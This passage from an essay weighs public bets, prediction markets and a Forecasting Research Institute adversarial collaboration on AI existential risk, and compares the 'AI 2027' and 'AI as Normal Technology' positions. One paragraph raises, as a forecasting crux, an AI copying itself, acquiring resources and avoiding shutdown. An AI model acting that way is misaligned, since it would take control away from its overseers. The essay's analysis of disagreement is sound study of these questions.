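10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those 10-to-1 odds, Brundage should be more than 91% sure that AI will succeed, although people may mind less about losing money to a good cause. The bet would be fair to Marcus even if he thought AI had a 90% chance. He plainly thinks its chances are much lower, but nobody could infer that from the odds.

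The bet is open until the end of 2027. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of tasks 7 to 9, which all demand work of the highest rank. Much will depend on the wording, as the Riemann proof shows. Many mathematicians would call the proof Nobel-caliber, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. Alpöge also says that he guided Claude to the right starting point, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that counts as "little or no human involvement". "Reliably", "engaging" and "almost any" are similarly open to interpretation in the other tasks.

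Wording that is easy to judge can miss what people want to know. Whether there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost perfectly clear, but that was not quite what Schwartz and Litt's readers wanted to know. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks closer to what people mean by intelligence, but they will have to argue about whether those tasks have been completed.

#### Betting on the end of the world

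Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem in their 2017 bet by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

The arrangement works, but it reveals little about what the bettors believe, because it is also a loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Someone who could earn that rate on the money would break even without believing that the world will end. Ordinary long-term bets have a milder version of this problem, since people who expect AI to make everyone rich by 2035 have little reason to want a few hundred dollars then.

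Prediction markets avoid relying on two individuals by letting many people bet on the same question, and the price gives a rough probability. That price can still change sharply. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump an overreaction. A market price publicly records what people were willing to stake on a given day, and they may all have been swayed by the same news.

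### Opponents who work together

Bets settle who was right, but only after the deadline, and they don't show why two informed people disagreed. Adversarial collaboration is meant to explain the disagreement. Opponents agree on a procedure, examine each other's reasons and try to find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one person's mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known attempt to settle a disagreement about AI by having the two sides discuss it at length. In the spring of 2023, it brought together 22 people. Half were specialists in the subject who were "concerned" about AI, and half were "skeptical", most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments and discussed them online and in calls, many of them for dozens of hours. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction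 or a collapse from which people never recover. The institute published the study in March 2024.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group moved slightly towards the skeptics, who hardly moved. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the skeptics' estimate.

The researchers thought ignorance of the opposing arguments was an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because the participants had engaged with them at length. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The two groups mostly disagreed about what would happen later, once AI was much more capable, and about how to reason about such questions. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The concerned participants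 thought that creating something more intelligent than people should be presumed dangerous without strong evidence that it would be safe.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

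Settling a crux may not narrow a disagreement on average. Suppose both sides think a test has a 50% chance of finding this ability. A concerned person would go to 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't, which averages to her current 20%. A skeptic would go to 0.2% or 0.04%, which averages to his current 0.12%. The gap between them would be 29.8 points after one result and just under 10 after the other, for an average of 19.88, the same as today. As long as the concerned person's estimate stays higher either way, a result can be expected to bring the two closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. People who share a forecast for 2030 but disagree about 2100 will have trouble finding a question whose answer they predict differently.

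The institute chose participants because they disagreed sharply, so the study is weak evidence about how readily other people change their minds. It also predates reasoning models and AI's results in mathematics. But the study makes it harder for either side to say that the other just hasn't heard the arguments.

The two groups were closer on a broader question: how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate was 40%, and the skeptical group's was 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon the harm would occur.

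### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They didn't try to convert each other or estimate probabilities. They listed what they all believed, and it was a good deal:

- Until "strong AGI" arrives, AI will be a normal technology. If people built and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be one.
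- Most existing benchmarks will probably be saturated soon, meaning that models will score close to the maximum.
- AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks that people find easy, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, so AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
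- Transparency, audits and reporting are useful, and governments need the capacity to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The prediction about benchmarks has held up well in later scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Both sides had signed it, so neither can claim it as a victory. Skeptics overlook this when they cite Narayanan and Kapoor against the latest benchmark record, as do enthusiasts when they cite the record against Narayanan and Kapoor.

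The policy items are useful whether AI capability grows slowly or explosively, so people who disagree about which will happen can support the same law for different reasons. Audits will still catch faulty products if growth is slow, and governments will badly need people who understand what is going on if it is explosive.

The *AI 2027* team still expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. The first item in the list shows that much of this disagreement depends on the arrival of strong AGI, since both sides agree about what AI will be like before it and broadly agree that it would change things afterwards.

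That item is also the weakest commitment. If the economy looks ordinary in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that AI is a normal technology, and the *AI 2027* team can say that strong AGI hasn't arrived yet. The statement includes no date or test that outsiders could use to tell whether strong AGI had arrived. Narayanan's later exception for recursive self-improvement is easier to turn into a question with a deadline, for example whether METR will find by the end of 2028 that AI has made an AI company's progress several times faster. The two teams would have to agree on how many times faster, and on what to do if the company redacts the evidence.
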